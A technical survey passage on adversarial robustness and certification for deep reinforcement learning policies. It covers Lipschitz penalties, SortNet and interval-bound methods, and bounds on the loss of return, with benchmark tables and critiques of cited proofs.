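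The other kind of penalty uses a gradient and needs no inner search. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, start from a true constraint: the squared length of ∇_s log π(a|s), the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation, must not exceed K² for any state and action. They call this maximum intractable and replace it with an average over states and actions from recent runs. They then turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight. Since K is a constant, it drops out, and training maximises

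J(π) − λ·E[‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²],

where J(π) is the expected return. The designer chooses λ but never sets a limit on the sensitivity, despite the method's name.

The penalty has a simple meaning for a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a mean action μ(s). The gradient is Jᵀ(a − μ(s))/σ², where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the observation. Averaged over the noise, its squared length is the sum of the squared entries of J, divided by σ². If training also adjusts σ, it can lower the penalty by increasing the noise without making the mean action less sensitive. The original constraint cannot hold for such a policy unless μ is constant, because the gradient grows without limit as a moves away from μ(s).

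### Why a low penalty is not a certificate

Average sensitivity can be low even if the policy is very sensitive at a few states. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 sampled states have a sensitivity of 1 and the last has a sensitivity of 100. The mean square is (9,999 + 10,000)/10,000, or about 2. This satisfies an average constraint with K = 1.5, which allows a mean square of up to 2.25, even though the last state's sensitivity is about 67 times K. Steep regions that contain no sampled states don't affect the penalty. If one visited state in a million lies in such a region, a batch of 10,000 misses it 99% of the time. An adversary can also push the observation into regions that the policy never visits in normal operation.

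The inner search can also introduce error, because gradient ascent on a neural network may stop at a local maximum. It then underestimates the largest change in the policy's output, and training penalises too little. Convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the change, so any error is an overestimate. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with both methods. For continuous actions, the gradient search needs added noise, because the difference between the outputs has zero gradient at the unperturbed observation. The table gives returns on three simulated robots under the strongest of five attacks, with unattacked returns in brackets.

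| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 734 (3,168) | 914 (4,620) | 884 (5,271) |
| Penalty, noisy gradient search | 1,403 (3,523) | 2,468 (4,912) | 6,074 (6,624) |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 1,224 (3,704) | 2,076 (4,487) | 4,690 (6,401) |

The gradient search did better against attacks on all three robots, but only the relaxation gives bounds that a proof can use. The PGD-trained Pong agent resisted attacks but had no certified actions, and the same pattern appeared in the Atari game BankHeist. An agent trained the same way kept 81% of its score under attack, compared with 4% for a plain agent, but its certification rate was 0%.

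Even a sound relaxation used during training covers only the sampled states and the network's weights at that training step. Certifying the finished network requires running the relaxation again on its final weights, at each observation to be certified.

Bukharin and colleagues point out that these penalties can also make training unstable, because a small change in the inner attack may cause a large change in the policy. They address this by making each policy update account for how the attack will respond. They also prove that a policy with a known Lipschitz constant loses only a limited amount of value under observation errors, but their training penalty encourages smoothness without establishing such a constant.

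### One constrained formulation for several penalties

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) relates three existing penalties to the gap between a policy's ordinary return and its return under the worst adversary. The first, which the paper calls SA, comes from Zhang and colleagues. The second, Radial, evaluates the training loss with the least favourable action probabilities that a perturbation could cause. The third, WocaR-RL, favours actions whose value remains high under attack.

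For SA, they prove that

gap ≤ 2·R_max/(1 − gamma)² · E_s[TV(s)],

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and TV(s) is the largest total variation distance that a perturbation can cause at s. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula corrects a constant in the 2020 paper, which was about 1% too small at gamma = 0.99.

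The average in this formula limits the loss of return if it is exact and taken over the states that the unattacked policy visits, but it does not limit the change in any single action. With gamma at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000, while two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if the average TV(s) is below 0.01.

Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL. Each bound contains the method's own term plus the SA term, and they use this to explain why adding SA helps. This argument is weak for WocaR-RL. By a standard identity, its own term in the bound equals minus the gap, so the bound is gap ≤ −gap + 2·(SA bound). This simplifies to gap ≤ SA bound, which gives no separate support for the WocaR-RL term.

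The new RaC methods treat robustness as a constraint and adjust λ during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial raise λ when the estimated gap exceeds a chosen fraction of the return and lower it otherwise. RaC-Mono instead uses the constraint that the worst-case return must never fall from one update to the next.

The experiments cover three simulated robots, with l-infinity perturbations of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 respectively. They test each method against 2,328 learned attackers per robot, whereas earlier studies used at most a few hundred. The attacks took about 33,000 CPU-hours in all. The table shows the lowest return across three families of attack, with the return without an attack in brackets.

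| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 (4,983) | 1,074 (2,276) | 3,866 (5,763) |
| Radial | 4,028 (4,054) | 859 (3,487) | 543 (3,114) |
| Radial + SA | 4,614 (5,272) | 1,054 (2,877) | 3,977 (4,588) |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 (5,903) | 1,487 (2,617) | 4,644 (5,585) |
| WocaR-RL | −89 (5,666) | 596 (3,317) | 185 (6,403) |
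| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,397 (4,786) | 1,151 (3,147) | 4,444 (4,800) |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 (5,335) | 1,157 (2,782) | 1,603 (4,434) |

Adding SA improved the results of both other penalties on every robot. A RaC method came first on each robot, but which one varied. These results come from the best agents found in a search over training settings, chosen partly for their performance under attack, so a typical training run may do worse.

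Training did not guarantee that agents would stay within their tolerances. The RaC-Radial agent for Hopper had a tolerance of 20% and lost 43% of its return. The RaC-SA agent for Walker2d had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the constraint applies to discounted return and the table gives total reward per episode, but such violations have clear causes. Training estimates R_max from the rewards seen so far, averages over sampled states, and omits a term for the change in the policy between updates. Andam and colleagues bound the effect of that omission, but with the same gamma and rewards as above, an average total variation distance of 0.01 between successive policies would allow an excess of 400, twice the largest possible gap.

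### Gradient penalties on humanoid robots

Chen and colleagues used a gradient penalty to make robots' actions smooth enough for real motors, rather than to resist an adversary. Simulated motors deliver any torque instantly, so policies trained in simulation learn to switch rapidly between extremes, which real motors cannot do. Engineers usually reduce this switching by rewarding smooth motion or filtering the actions, but both methods need tuning for each robot. In simulation, the penalty reduced action jitter, a measure of how abruptly the actions change, from 42.2 to 3.2, compared with 5.7 for smoothness rewards and 7.9 for a low-pass filter. The task return was 26.0 with the penalty, 26.6 with smoothness rewards and 28.9 with no smoothing. Policies trained with the penalty also walked on real humanoid robots without further training.

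A policy with low jitter can still be sensitive to observation errors. Jitter measures how much actions change between successive observations as the robot moves. An adversary can perturb the observation in a direction in which it never changes during normal walking, and a small error in that direction may change the action sharply.

In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura derive the limit on the policy from a physical requirement: how far a joint or hand should yield when something pushes it. The policy sends a target angle to each joint, and a simple controller applies a torque proportional to the distance from that target, with a gain K_p. But the policy also observes the joint angle, so a push changes the target too. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is

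K_eq = K_p·(1 − αJ),

where J is the slope of the policy's output with respect to the angle and α, here 0.25, scales that output. If K_p is 100 newton-metres per radian, a policy with J = 0 has a stiffness of 100 and one with J = 2 has a stiffness of 50. An ordinary gradient penalty pulls J towards zero and so cannot bring the stiffness below K_p.

Compliance can therefore require the policy to be more sensitive to an observation. If the joint controller still reads the true angle, an error of 0.01 radians in the angle that the policy sees changes the torque by 0.5 newton-metres when J = 2 and has no effect on the torque when J = 0.

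For several joints, the stiffness limit becomes a matrix that allows a different stiffness in each direction. Training penalizes the policy at sampled states where it exceeds the limit. The units in the printed formula are inconsistent. For one joint, the formula limits stiffness to the square root of the stated budget, which is stricter than intended for any budget above 1.

He and Nakamura tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on hardware. While the simulated robot stepped in place, its stiffness stayed within the budget in randomly sampled directions, whereas a policy with a single limit for all directions repeatedly exceeded it. In another simulation, with a constant 40-newton load on the hand, the measured stiffness was about 400 newtons per metre under a budget of 200. This measurement is estimated from the hand's displacement and is not exactly the quantity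 the penalty controls, but a twofold discrepancy would be serious in a safety case.

When a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked a rope tied to the real robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the penalty and 2.4 seconds without it. The penalty also cut the robot's body rotation rate by about half when it stepped on foam pads. The hardware tests did not include the single-limit policy, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from making the limit depend on direction. A proof by He and Nakamura translates the stiffness requirement into a condition on the policy, but they do not prove that the trained network meets it. The condition also covers only joint positions, not velocities or other inputs.

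### Networks that adapt their own limit

*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also traces fluctuating actions to a high Lipschitz constant, but it changes the network instead of only adding a penalty. It uses multi-dimensional gradient normalisation to constrain networks with several inputs and outputs to an adaptive Lipschitz constant. A later paper, *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots*, combines the same normalisation with a second network that adjusts the local constant as the robot moves, to balance performance against robustness.

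An adaptive limit suits policies that need to react sharply in a few situations. However, the proof must cover every observation within epsilon of the current one, including those where the second network would allow a larger constant, so a certifier cannot rely on the constant at the current observation alone.

### When a penalty is enough

A penalty is enough when the designer can measure the desired property directly and tolerate occasional failures. Smoother walking meets both conditions, and *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still uses the sampled gradient penalty for this purpose.

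The gradient penalty may not be the best tool even for producing smooth motion. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared it in simulation with well-chosen smoothness rewards and with their own method, which sets separate limits on upper-body and lower-body motion. At least one lower-body joint exceeded its acceleration limit on 2.09% of steps with the gradient penalty and on 0.16% with either alternative. They did not test the gradient penalty on hardware.

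Claiming that a policy is safe under every perturbation up to epsilon requires a proof for the trained network, however low the penalty was in training. The penalty can still make that proof easier, because a less sensitive network tends to have tighter output bounds and larger action margins. Zhang and colleagues trained their fully certified Pong agent with such a penalty, then proved its robustness with a separate calculation at each frame.

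## Certifying that a discrete action does not change

Certifying a discrete action at a given frame requires the action margin and a limit on how much a perturbation can change the scores. A Lipschitz bound gives a single limit that holds for all frames. Interval methods, which work on ordinary networks, compute a new limit at each frame.

### The margin rule

If a network has a Lipschitz bound of L, with the l-infinity norm measuring both input and output, a perturbation of size epsilon changes each action's score by at most L·epsilon. In the worst case, the best action's score falls by L·epsilon and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the margin between them shrinks by 2·L·epsilon. The chosen action therefore cannot change if the margin exceeds 2·L·epsilon. In the earlier Pong frame, the margin between "up" and "stay" is 0.06, so a network with a bound of 1 would choose the same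 action under any perturbation smaller than 0.03, or about seven and a half grey levels.

In the l2 norm, a smaller margin is enough: the action cannot change if the margin is above √2·L·epsilon. The vector of scores moves by at most L·epsilon, so if the best score falls by u and the runner-up rises by v, then u² + v² ≤ (L·epsilon)². The margin shrinks by u + v, which is largest when u and v are equal and is then at most √2·L·epsilon. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the certified radius for any l_p norm as (2^(1/p)/2)·margin/L.

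The rule also works while the agent is running, when it sees only the altered frame. The true frame lies within epsilon of the altered one, so if the margin at the altered frame is large enough, the true frame would have produced the same action.

Margins from different networks can't be compared directly. Multiplying a network's last layer by ten multiplies both its margins and its Lipschitz constant by ten, but doesn't change its actions or certified radii. The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound. The rewards set the scale of a DQN's scores, whereas training can increase the scale of the scores that a policy feeds into a softmax.

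### When the bound and the attack use different norms

A bound in the l2 norm gives weak certificates against an l-infinity attack. A change of one grey level, or 1/255, in every pixel of the four-frame Pong input has an l2 length of about 0.66. The most robust Pong policy of Barbara and colleagues had an l2 bound of 10. If that bound applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, certifying an action against this change requires its score to exceed the runner-up's by more than √2 × 10 × 0.66, or about 9.3. In a softmax policy, that margin makes the best action about 11,000 times as likely as the runner-up.

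A policy may be far more robust than this calculation can prove. The l-infinity attack on the same policy needed a change of about two grey levels to make the policy lose. The converted certificate must assume that the network responds at its maximum rate to a change spread evenly over all the pixels, which may never happen.

Converting in the other direction, from l-infinity to l2, keeps the radius the same, because the l-infinity norm of a perturbation never exceeds its l2 norm. An l-infinity certificate for 1/255 therefore also covers every l2 perturbation of length up to 1/255. But that l2 radius is tiny, equivalent to one pixel changing by one grey level.

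### A layer built for the l-infinity norm

One way to obtain an l-infinity bound is to limit the weights of an ordinary network. A linear layer has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that this restriction can severely limit the network. Suppose a unit must detect whether any one of d pixels is lit in a dark picture. It has to divide a total weight of 1 among the pixels, so a single lit pixel changes its output by only about 1/d. The maximum of the pixels would change by 1, even though it also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

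The theorem covers every yes-or-no rule on black-and-white inputs that ignores the order of the inputs and does not always give the same answer. For each such rule, there is a dataset on which no weight-limited network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's depth or activation function. Yet some function with the same Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same data. For a single 84 by 84 frame, d is 7,056, so the limit is less than a fiftieth of a grey level. The theorem does not mean that every task is this hard, but it covers tasks as simple as detecting whether any pixel is lit.

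Their alternative, SortNet, builds sorting into each unit. Unit k adds its own bias b_kj to each input x_j, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum:

output_k = Σ_i (1 − ρ)·ρ^(i−1) · (i-th largest value of |x_j + b_kj|).

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. If a unit has the inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the biases 0.1, −0.5 and −0.4, the absolute values of their sums, from largest to smallest, are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The output is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.343. Training adjusts the biases but not the weights.

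No step of this calculation increases the largest change in any input. Adding a bias leaves differences unchanged, and taking absolute values cannot increase them. Sorting does not increase the largest change either, because if every number in a list moves by at most epsilon, so does the i-th largest value. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum also moves by at most epsilon. A stack of such layers therefore has an l-infinity Lipschitz bound of 1.

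Sorting thousands of numbers for every unit would make training slow, so SortNet estimates the sum instead. It drops each value with probability ρ and takes the largest one left. In the example, the largest remaining value is 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average is again 0.343.

### Training a SortNet policy by imitation

Nie and colleagues' method, SortRL, uses SortNet for policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains SortNet poorly. Each layer's outputs are never negative, so they increase from layer to layer unless the network subtracts their mean, and that mean keeps changing during training because the agent visits different states as it improves.

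SortRL avoids the problem by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. An ordinary network, the teacher, first learns the game with DQN or PPO. It then plays without interference while the researchers record what it sees and does: 100,000 frames for each video game. A SortNet student trains on this fixed dataset with the loss

λ·L_CE + L_Rob.

The cross-entropy term L_CE trains the student to choose the teacher's action. It first multiplies the student's scores by a learned factor, because a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 cannot scale them up itself. This factor does not affect the chosen action or the margins used for certification.

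L_Rob is a hinge loss that equals minus the margin when the student agrees with the teacher and its margin is at most a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. Training therefore widens the margins of correct decisions up to θ and does not reinforce wrong ones. For video games, Nie and colleagues set θ to 2.2·epsilon, where epsilon is the largest perturbation the agent should resist. This is slightly above the 2·epsilon that the proof requires, and gives a θ of about 0.043 when epsilon is 5/255. The weight λ shrinks during training, so the student first learns to play and then learns to widen its margins.

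The game limits how wide the margins can be. If two frames require different actions and differ by at most 10 grey levels in any pixel, no policy that acts correctly on both can have a certified radius above 5 grey levels at both.

The networks for video games add two ordinary linear layers on top of a SortNet with six sorting layers. The linear layers add expressive power but don't have a Lipschitz bound of 1 by construction. Nie and colleagues state that interval bounds cover these layers, but their formula for the certification rate counts every frame whose margin is at least 2·epsilon. That test is valid only if the whole network has a bound of 1. For similar networks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the Lipschitz bound for the sorting layers and then pass intervals through the layers on top. Before reusing a SortRL certificate, it is worth checking that the code does the same.

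### What the Atari results prove

Nie and colleagues tested SortRL on four Atari games, and the table shows scores for two of them under a ten-step PGD attack. SA-DQN is the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with convex relaxation in 2020, and A3C is another standard training algorithm. The last column gives the action certification rate, but only for an epsilon of 1/255.

| Game and agent | No attack | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
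|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, plain A3C | 21 | 21 | −17.85 | 0% |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.75 | 100% |
| Pong, WocaR | 21 | 21 | −20.70 | 59.1% |
| Pong, Radial with DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.5% |
| Pong, SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, WocaR | 44,156 | 38,720 | 3,490 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner, Radial with DQN | 44,495 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |
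| RoadRunner, Radial with A3C | 34,825 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 92.3% |
| RoadRunner, SortRL | 43,697 | 39,766 | 40,905 | 99.98% |

SortRL has proofs that nearly every action stays the same at 1/255, but the evidence at 5/255 comes only from testing it against an attack. Its RoadRunner score there, 40,905 against 31,545 for the best rival, shows only that this one attack did not do much harm. A certificate implies little about perturbations beyond its radius. On Pong, SA-DQN has a proof for every action at 1/255 but loses almost every point at 5/255.

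An action without a proof may still be safe. The WocaR agent had proofs for only 59% of its actions in Pong and still won every point at 3/255. The plain A3C agent, which had no robust training and no certified actions, also won every point. Loose bounds may explain some of the missing proofs, because *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a certification rate of 97.9% for WocaR on Pong. The two figures may come from different trained agents or different ways of computing the bounds, so certification rates from separate papers are hard to compare.

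Nie and colleagues report SortRL's certified rates at an epsilon of 1/255 but not at any larger epsilon. They could have computed the rates for larger values, including 5/255, from the same frames, because a single evaluation of the network gives the margin, and the margin determines the certified radius.

The comparison at 5/255 also favours SortRL because the agents were trained for different perturbation sizes. The Radial and SA-DQN agents were trained only with an epsilon of 1/255, while SortRL's margin threshold was set for the largest perturbation it was meant to resist. On RoadRunner at 3/255, the difference between SortRL and Radial with DQN is within the spread between runs. Some of the gap at 5/255 may therefore come from the training target rather than the architecture.

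*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) offers a fairer comparison for SortRL. Its method builds on Radial and raises epsilon in stages during training. Nie and colleagues compared it with SortRL under a set of stronger attacks. On RoadRunner, the best curriculum agent scored higher than SortRL at 5/255 (42,490 against 39,924) and 10/255 (37,665 against 35,297), but much lower at 15/255 (25,325 against 32,433). The same attacks cut the score of Radial with DQN at 5/255 from 23,820 to 7,195, so much of its apparent robustness in the table was due to a weak attack.

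SortRL also did well on two ProcGen games, for which a program generates new levels. The table gives Jumper scores, first on the training levels and then on the full range of levels.

| Agent | Training levels, no attack | Training levels, 5/255 | All levels, no attack | All levels, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Radial with PPO | 6.59 | 6.83 | 3.85 | 3.59 |
| SortRL | 9.10 | 9.10 | 4.65 | 4.65 |

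The attack has no visible effect on SortRL's score, but moving to unfamiliar levels halves it, so a policy that resists pixel errors can still play badly on new levels. In Coinrun, the other game, SortRL scored 7.20 on the full range of levels under attacks of size 5/255, compared with 6.67 for Radial and 3.36 for PPO. Nie and colleagues give no certification rates for either game, so the evidence for robustness in both comes only from testing the policies against attacks.

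In four simpler control tasks, SortRL's score generally fell much more slowly than its PPO teacher's as perturbations to the normalised readings grew to 0.2. Without perturbations, SortRL scored slightly below the teacher on two tasks, mountain car and lunar landing. Nie and colleagues suggest that the wider margins reduce expressive power somewhat.

### Passing intervals through an ordinary network

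Instead of using a special architecture, one can calculate how far an ordinary network's scores can move at a given frame. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, starts by giving every pixel a range from epsilon below its value to epsilon above it. If the ranges entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the ranges leaving it have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on both ends of each range. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit on each action's score.

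These ranges are safe but often too wide, because the method does not account for how the quantities it tracks depend on each other. Suppose a hidden unit h can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the network scores "up" as h + 0.2 and "stay" as h. The ranges are 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7, which overlap even though "up" always scores 0.2 higher. In SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem at the output by bounding the difference between two scores directly. The same problem occurs in the hidden layers, where only a tighter relaxation can reduce it.

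Tighter relaxations take longer to compute. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation takes about twice as long as evaluating the network, while the slowest relaxations can take several orders of magnitude longer. They chose a method in between, which combines intervals with a backward pass and takes a few times as long as an evaluation.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use plain intervals to train Radial. For a DQN, their loss penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action a and the range of each other action y:

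Σ_y D_y · max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + D_y/2), where D_y = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)).

Suppose a perturbation can move each score in the Pong frame (0.80 for "up", 0.74 for "stay" and 0.31 for "down") by up to 0.2. "Stay" overlaps heavily with "up", but its D is only 0.06, so it adds 0.06 × 0.37 ≈ 0.022 to the loss. "Down" doesn't overlap with "up", but it comes closer than the required gap and its D is 0.49, so it adds 0.49 × 0.155 ≈ 0.076. Training therefore puts more weight on preventing switches to much lower-scoring actions than on preventing switches between nearly equal ones. This may explain why Radial still wins at 5/255 on Pong despite having fewer certified actions than SA-DQN. It also trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

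Oikarinen and colleagues refuse to call such training a "certified defense" because it gives no certificate on unseen data. A built-in Lipschitz bound limits how far the scores can move at every frame, including unseen ones, but the user still has to check the margin at each new frame.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared the two routes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table shows the share of test images that each method classified correctly with a proof, and the time it took in seconds. CROWN-IBP is a tighter relaxation than plain intervals, and COLT uses a much slower search based on mixed-integer programming.

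| Method | Training, per pass | Certifying the test set | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, improved training | 70.4 | 4.02 | 52.9% | 35.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 87.2 | 7.01 | 54.0% | 33.1% |
| COLT | 252 | about 100,000 | 60.5% | 27.5% |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 8.00 | 56.7% | 40.4% |

SortNet took less time to train and produced more certificates than either interval-based method. COLT produced even more certificates at the smaller radius, but took more than a day to do so. These results are for classifiers. No comparison among the Atari results is equally controlled, because the agents differ in training algorithm, training epsilon and proof method.

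The interval route has the practical advantage of working on an already trained network, but the bounds are often too loose to use unless the network was trained for them. The PGD-trained Pong agent, for example, had no certified actions.

An agent can also use these bounds to choose its action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, which takes a trained DQN, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all true states within epsilon of the observation, and picks the action with the highest lower bound. If "up" scores 0.80 but could be as low as 0.50, and "stay" scores 0.74 but cannot fall below 0.60, CARRL chooses "stay". Because CARRL does not try to keep the original action, an action certification rate would not measure how well it works.

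In a task where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, random noise cut an ordinary DQN's average from 199 steps to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. The network had only two layers of four units. CARRL's guarantee applies to the DQN's estimate of the return, so it is only as good as that estimate. A later version of the work, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), leaves open how to extend the analysis to continuous actions.

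### Progress since SortRL

Newer methods have raised scores under attack more clearly than they have raised the share of certified actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues observe that small perturbations rarely change which action is truly best. If they never do, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack, and robustness need not lower the score. This assumption excludes cases like the three-state example, where the adversary is unlimited, but they argue that such exceptions are a negligible share of the states in complex tasks.

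Ordinary DQN agents aim for that same policy but are fragile, and Li, Zhang and colleagues trace this fragility to how training measures error. A DQN minimises the average error in its Q-values, which can be small even if the errors are large on a few rare inputs, and an adversary can search for those inputs. Their method, CAR-DQN, instead minimises an approximation of the largest error. An earlier version appeared in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), and the 2025 paper extends the idea to PPO and continuous actions.

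On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored about 49,400 both with and without an attack, more than any agent in SortRL's comparison. Its certification rate was 76.0%, compared with 99.4% for Radial. CAR-DQN therefore suits a user who judges agents by their scores under known attacks, but a user who needs a proof for each action would choose Radial or SortRL. The theory does not make up for the missing certificates, because it describes the ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

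*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies for larger certified radii, and it improved on its baselines in a cart-balancing task at every radius and noise level tested. But its certificates come from averaging the policy over random noise, and they bound the expected return rather than guarantee that each action stays the same.

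## From a bound on actions to a bound on return

If a deterministic policy with continuous actions has a Lipschitz bound of L, a perturbation of at most epsilon is guaranteed to change the action by at most L·epsilon. On the simulated robot Humanoid, whose motor commands range from −0.4 to 0.4, an l-infinity bound of 5 and an epsilon of 0.03 limit the change to 0.15, about a fifth of the range.

This guarantee covers a single step, but errors compound over a run, so a bound on the return has to account for how each altered action affects later steps.

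### The loss for a randomised policy

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* derives such a bound for policies that output action probabilities, with rewards between 0 and R_max. The proof compares the policy π, acting on true observations, with π∘μ, the same policy acting on observations that an adversary μ has altered.

It starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. Imagine an agent that follows π for the first t steps and π∘μ from then on. Increasing t by one changes only how the agent chooses a single action. Adding up these changes over all t gives the whole difference in value:

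V^π(s) − V^(π∘μ)(s) = 1/(1 − gamma) · E[ Q(s′, a) − V(s′) ].

Here Q and V are the Q-values and values of the attacked policy π∘μ. The average is over the states s′ that π visits, weighting later visits less, and over the actions a that π takes there.

The value V(s′) is itself an average of Q(s′, a), weighted by the attacked policy's action probabilities. The expected difference at s′ is therefore

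Σ_a Q(s′, a) · [π(a|s′) − π(a|μ(s′))].

The attack moves probability from some actions to others, and the amount it moves is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. All the Q-values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − gamma), so moving an amount x of probability costs at most x·R_max/(1 − gamma). If L bounds the rate at which the action probabilities change, in total variation distance, then x is at most L·epsilon. Substituting this into the lemma gives

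loss of return ≤ R_max/(1 − gamma)² · L·epsilon.

The theorem's printed proof treats the sum of absolute probability differences as equal to the total variation distance, although the sum is twice as large. The bound still holds because the Q-values are never negative. If rewards range from −R_max to R_max, the constant doubles. The theorem also states the bound using the policy's sensitivity at a single state, but the proof requires the largest sensitivity over all the states visited, so anyone applying the theorem should use a global bound.

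The bound requires no assumptions about the environment. Bukharin and colleagues prove a similar bound that explicitly covers adversaries whose behaviour changes over time. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, against a fixed policy, some adversary that always treats a given state the same way does as much damage as possible, so adversaries that change over time are no stronger.

### When the bound proves nothing

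Like Andam and colleagues' bound for SA, this bound is uninformative unless the policy changes very little under attack. No attack can reduce the return by more than R_max/(1 − gamma), so the bound is informative only if L·epsilon is below 1 − gamma, which is 0.01 at gamma = 0.99 and 0.001 at gamma = 0.999. *Robust Behavior Cloning* does not state this condition.

A better proof would not tighten the bound on return much. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and earns 1 per step until a wrong step makes it fall, after which it earns nothing. Without an attack it never errs, and its return is 100 at gamma = 0.99. If L·epsilon is 0.01, an attack can give each step a 1% chance of being wrong, which lowers the return to 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

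The theorem allows a loss of 100 in this case. A sharper argument follows the two policies until their actions first differ and assumes that the attacked one earns nothing afterwards. With x = L·epsilon, it gives

loss of return ≤ R_max·x / [(1 − gamma)(1 − gamma + gamma·x)].

This equals the loss in the ledge example, so no bound that uses only L, epsilon, gamma and R_max can be tighter. A stronger guarantee requires evidence that small mistakes in the environment reduce return only slightly.

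The certifier must also convert the network's Lipschitz bound into a bound on action probabilities. For a softmax policy with m actions, the paper multiplies the network's l-infinity bound by m²/2. One of its experiments uses CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, with a target bound of 10 and an epsilon of 0.1. These values give a limit of 2 on the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1.

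The factor m²/2 is larger than necessary. If no score moves by more than d, the softmax probabilities move by at most d/2 in total variation distance, regardless of the number of actions. For CartPole this bound is 0.5, still 50 times too large for the theorem. Under the sharper formula, a policy with an unattacked return of 100 would have a guaranteed return of about 1.

Policies that add Gaussian noise to a continuous action face a similar limit. Moving the mean by a distance d changes the distribution by at most about 0.4·d/σ in total variation distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At gamma = 0.99, the bound becomes vacuous once the attack moves the mean by more than 2.5% of σ. The paper's formula for this case multiplies by the size of the noise where it should divide, so it is unsuitable for a certificate.

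### Deterministic policies and deterministic simulators

The total variation distance between two different fixed actions is 1, however close the actions are. For deterministic policies, the paper therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two fixed actions, this is the distance between them.

The loss at each state is now Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s′, π(μ(s′))), which is at most L·epsilon times the rate at which Q-values change with the action. The theorem bounds that rate and concludes that

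loss of return ≤ 1/(1 − gamma) · [L_r + gamma·R_max·L_P/(1 − gamma)] · L·epsilon.

L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state and the action, and L_P does the same for the next-state probabilities, measured in total variation distance. When gamma is 0.99 and R_max, L_r and L_P are all 1, the constant is 100 × 100 = 10,000, the same as for randomised policies.

However, no finite L_P exists for a deterministic simulator, which was also a problem for Bukharin and colleagues' theorem about smooth policies. The bound therefore does not apply to three of the paper's four test tasks, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. These are robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the current state and command fully determine the next state. The paper does not discuss this. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also treats MuJoCo environments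 as Lipschitz.

Random noise in the dynamics would make L_P finite, but it could still be very large. Suppose that changing the command shifts the next state by the same amount, and that the dynamics add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then L_P is about 40 and the constant is about 400,000.

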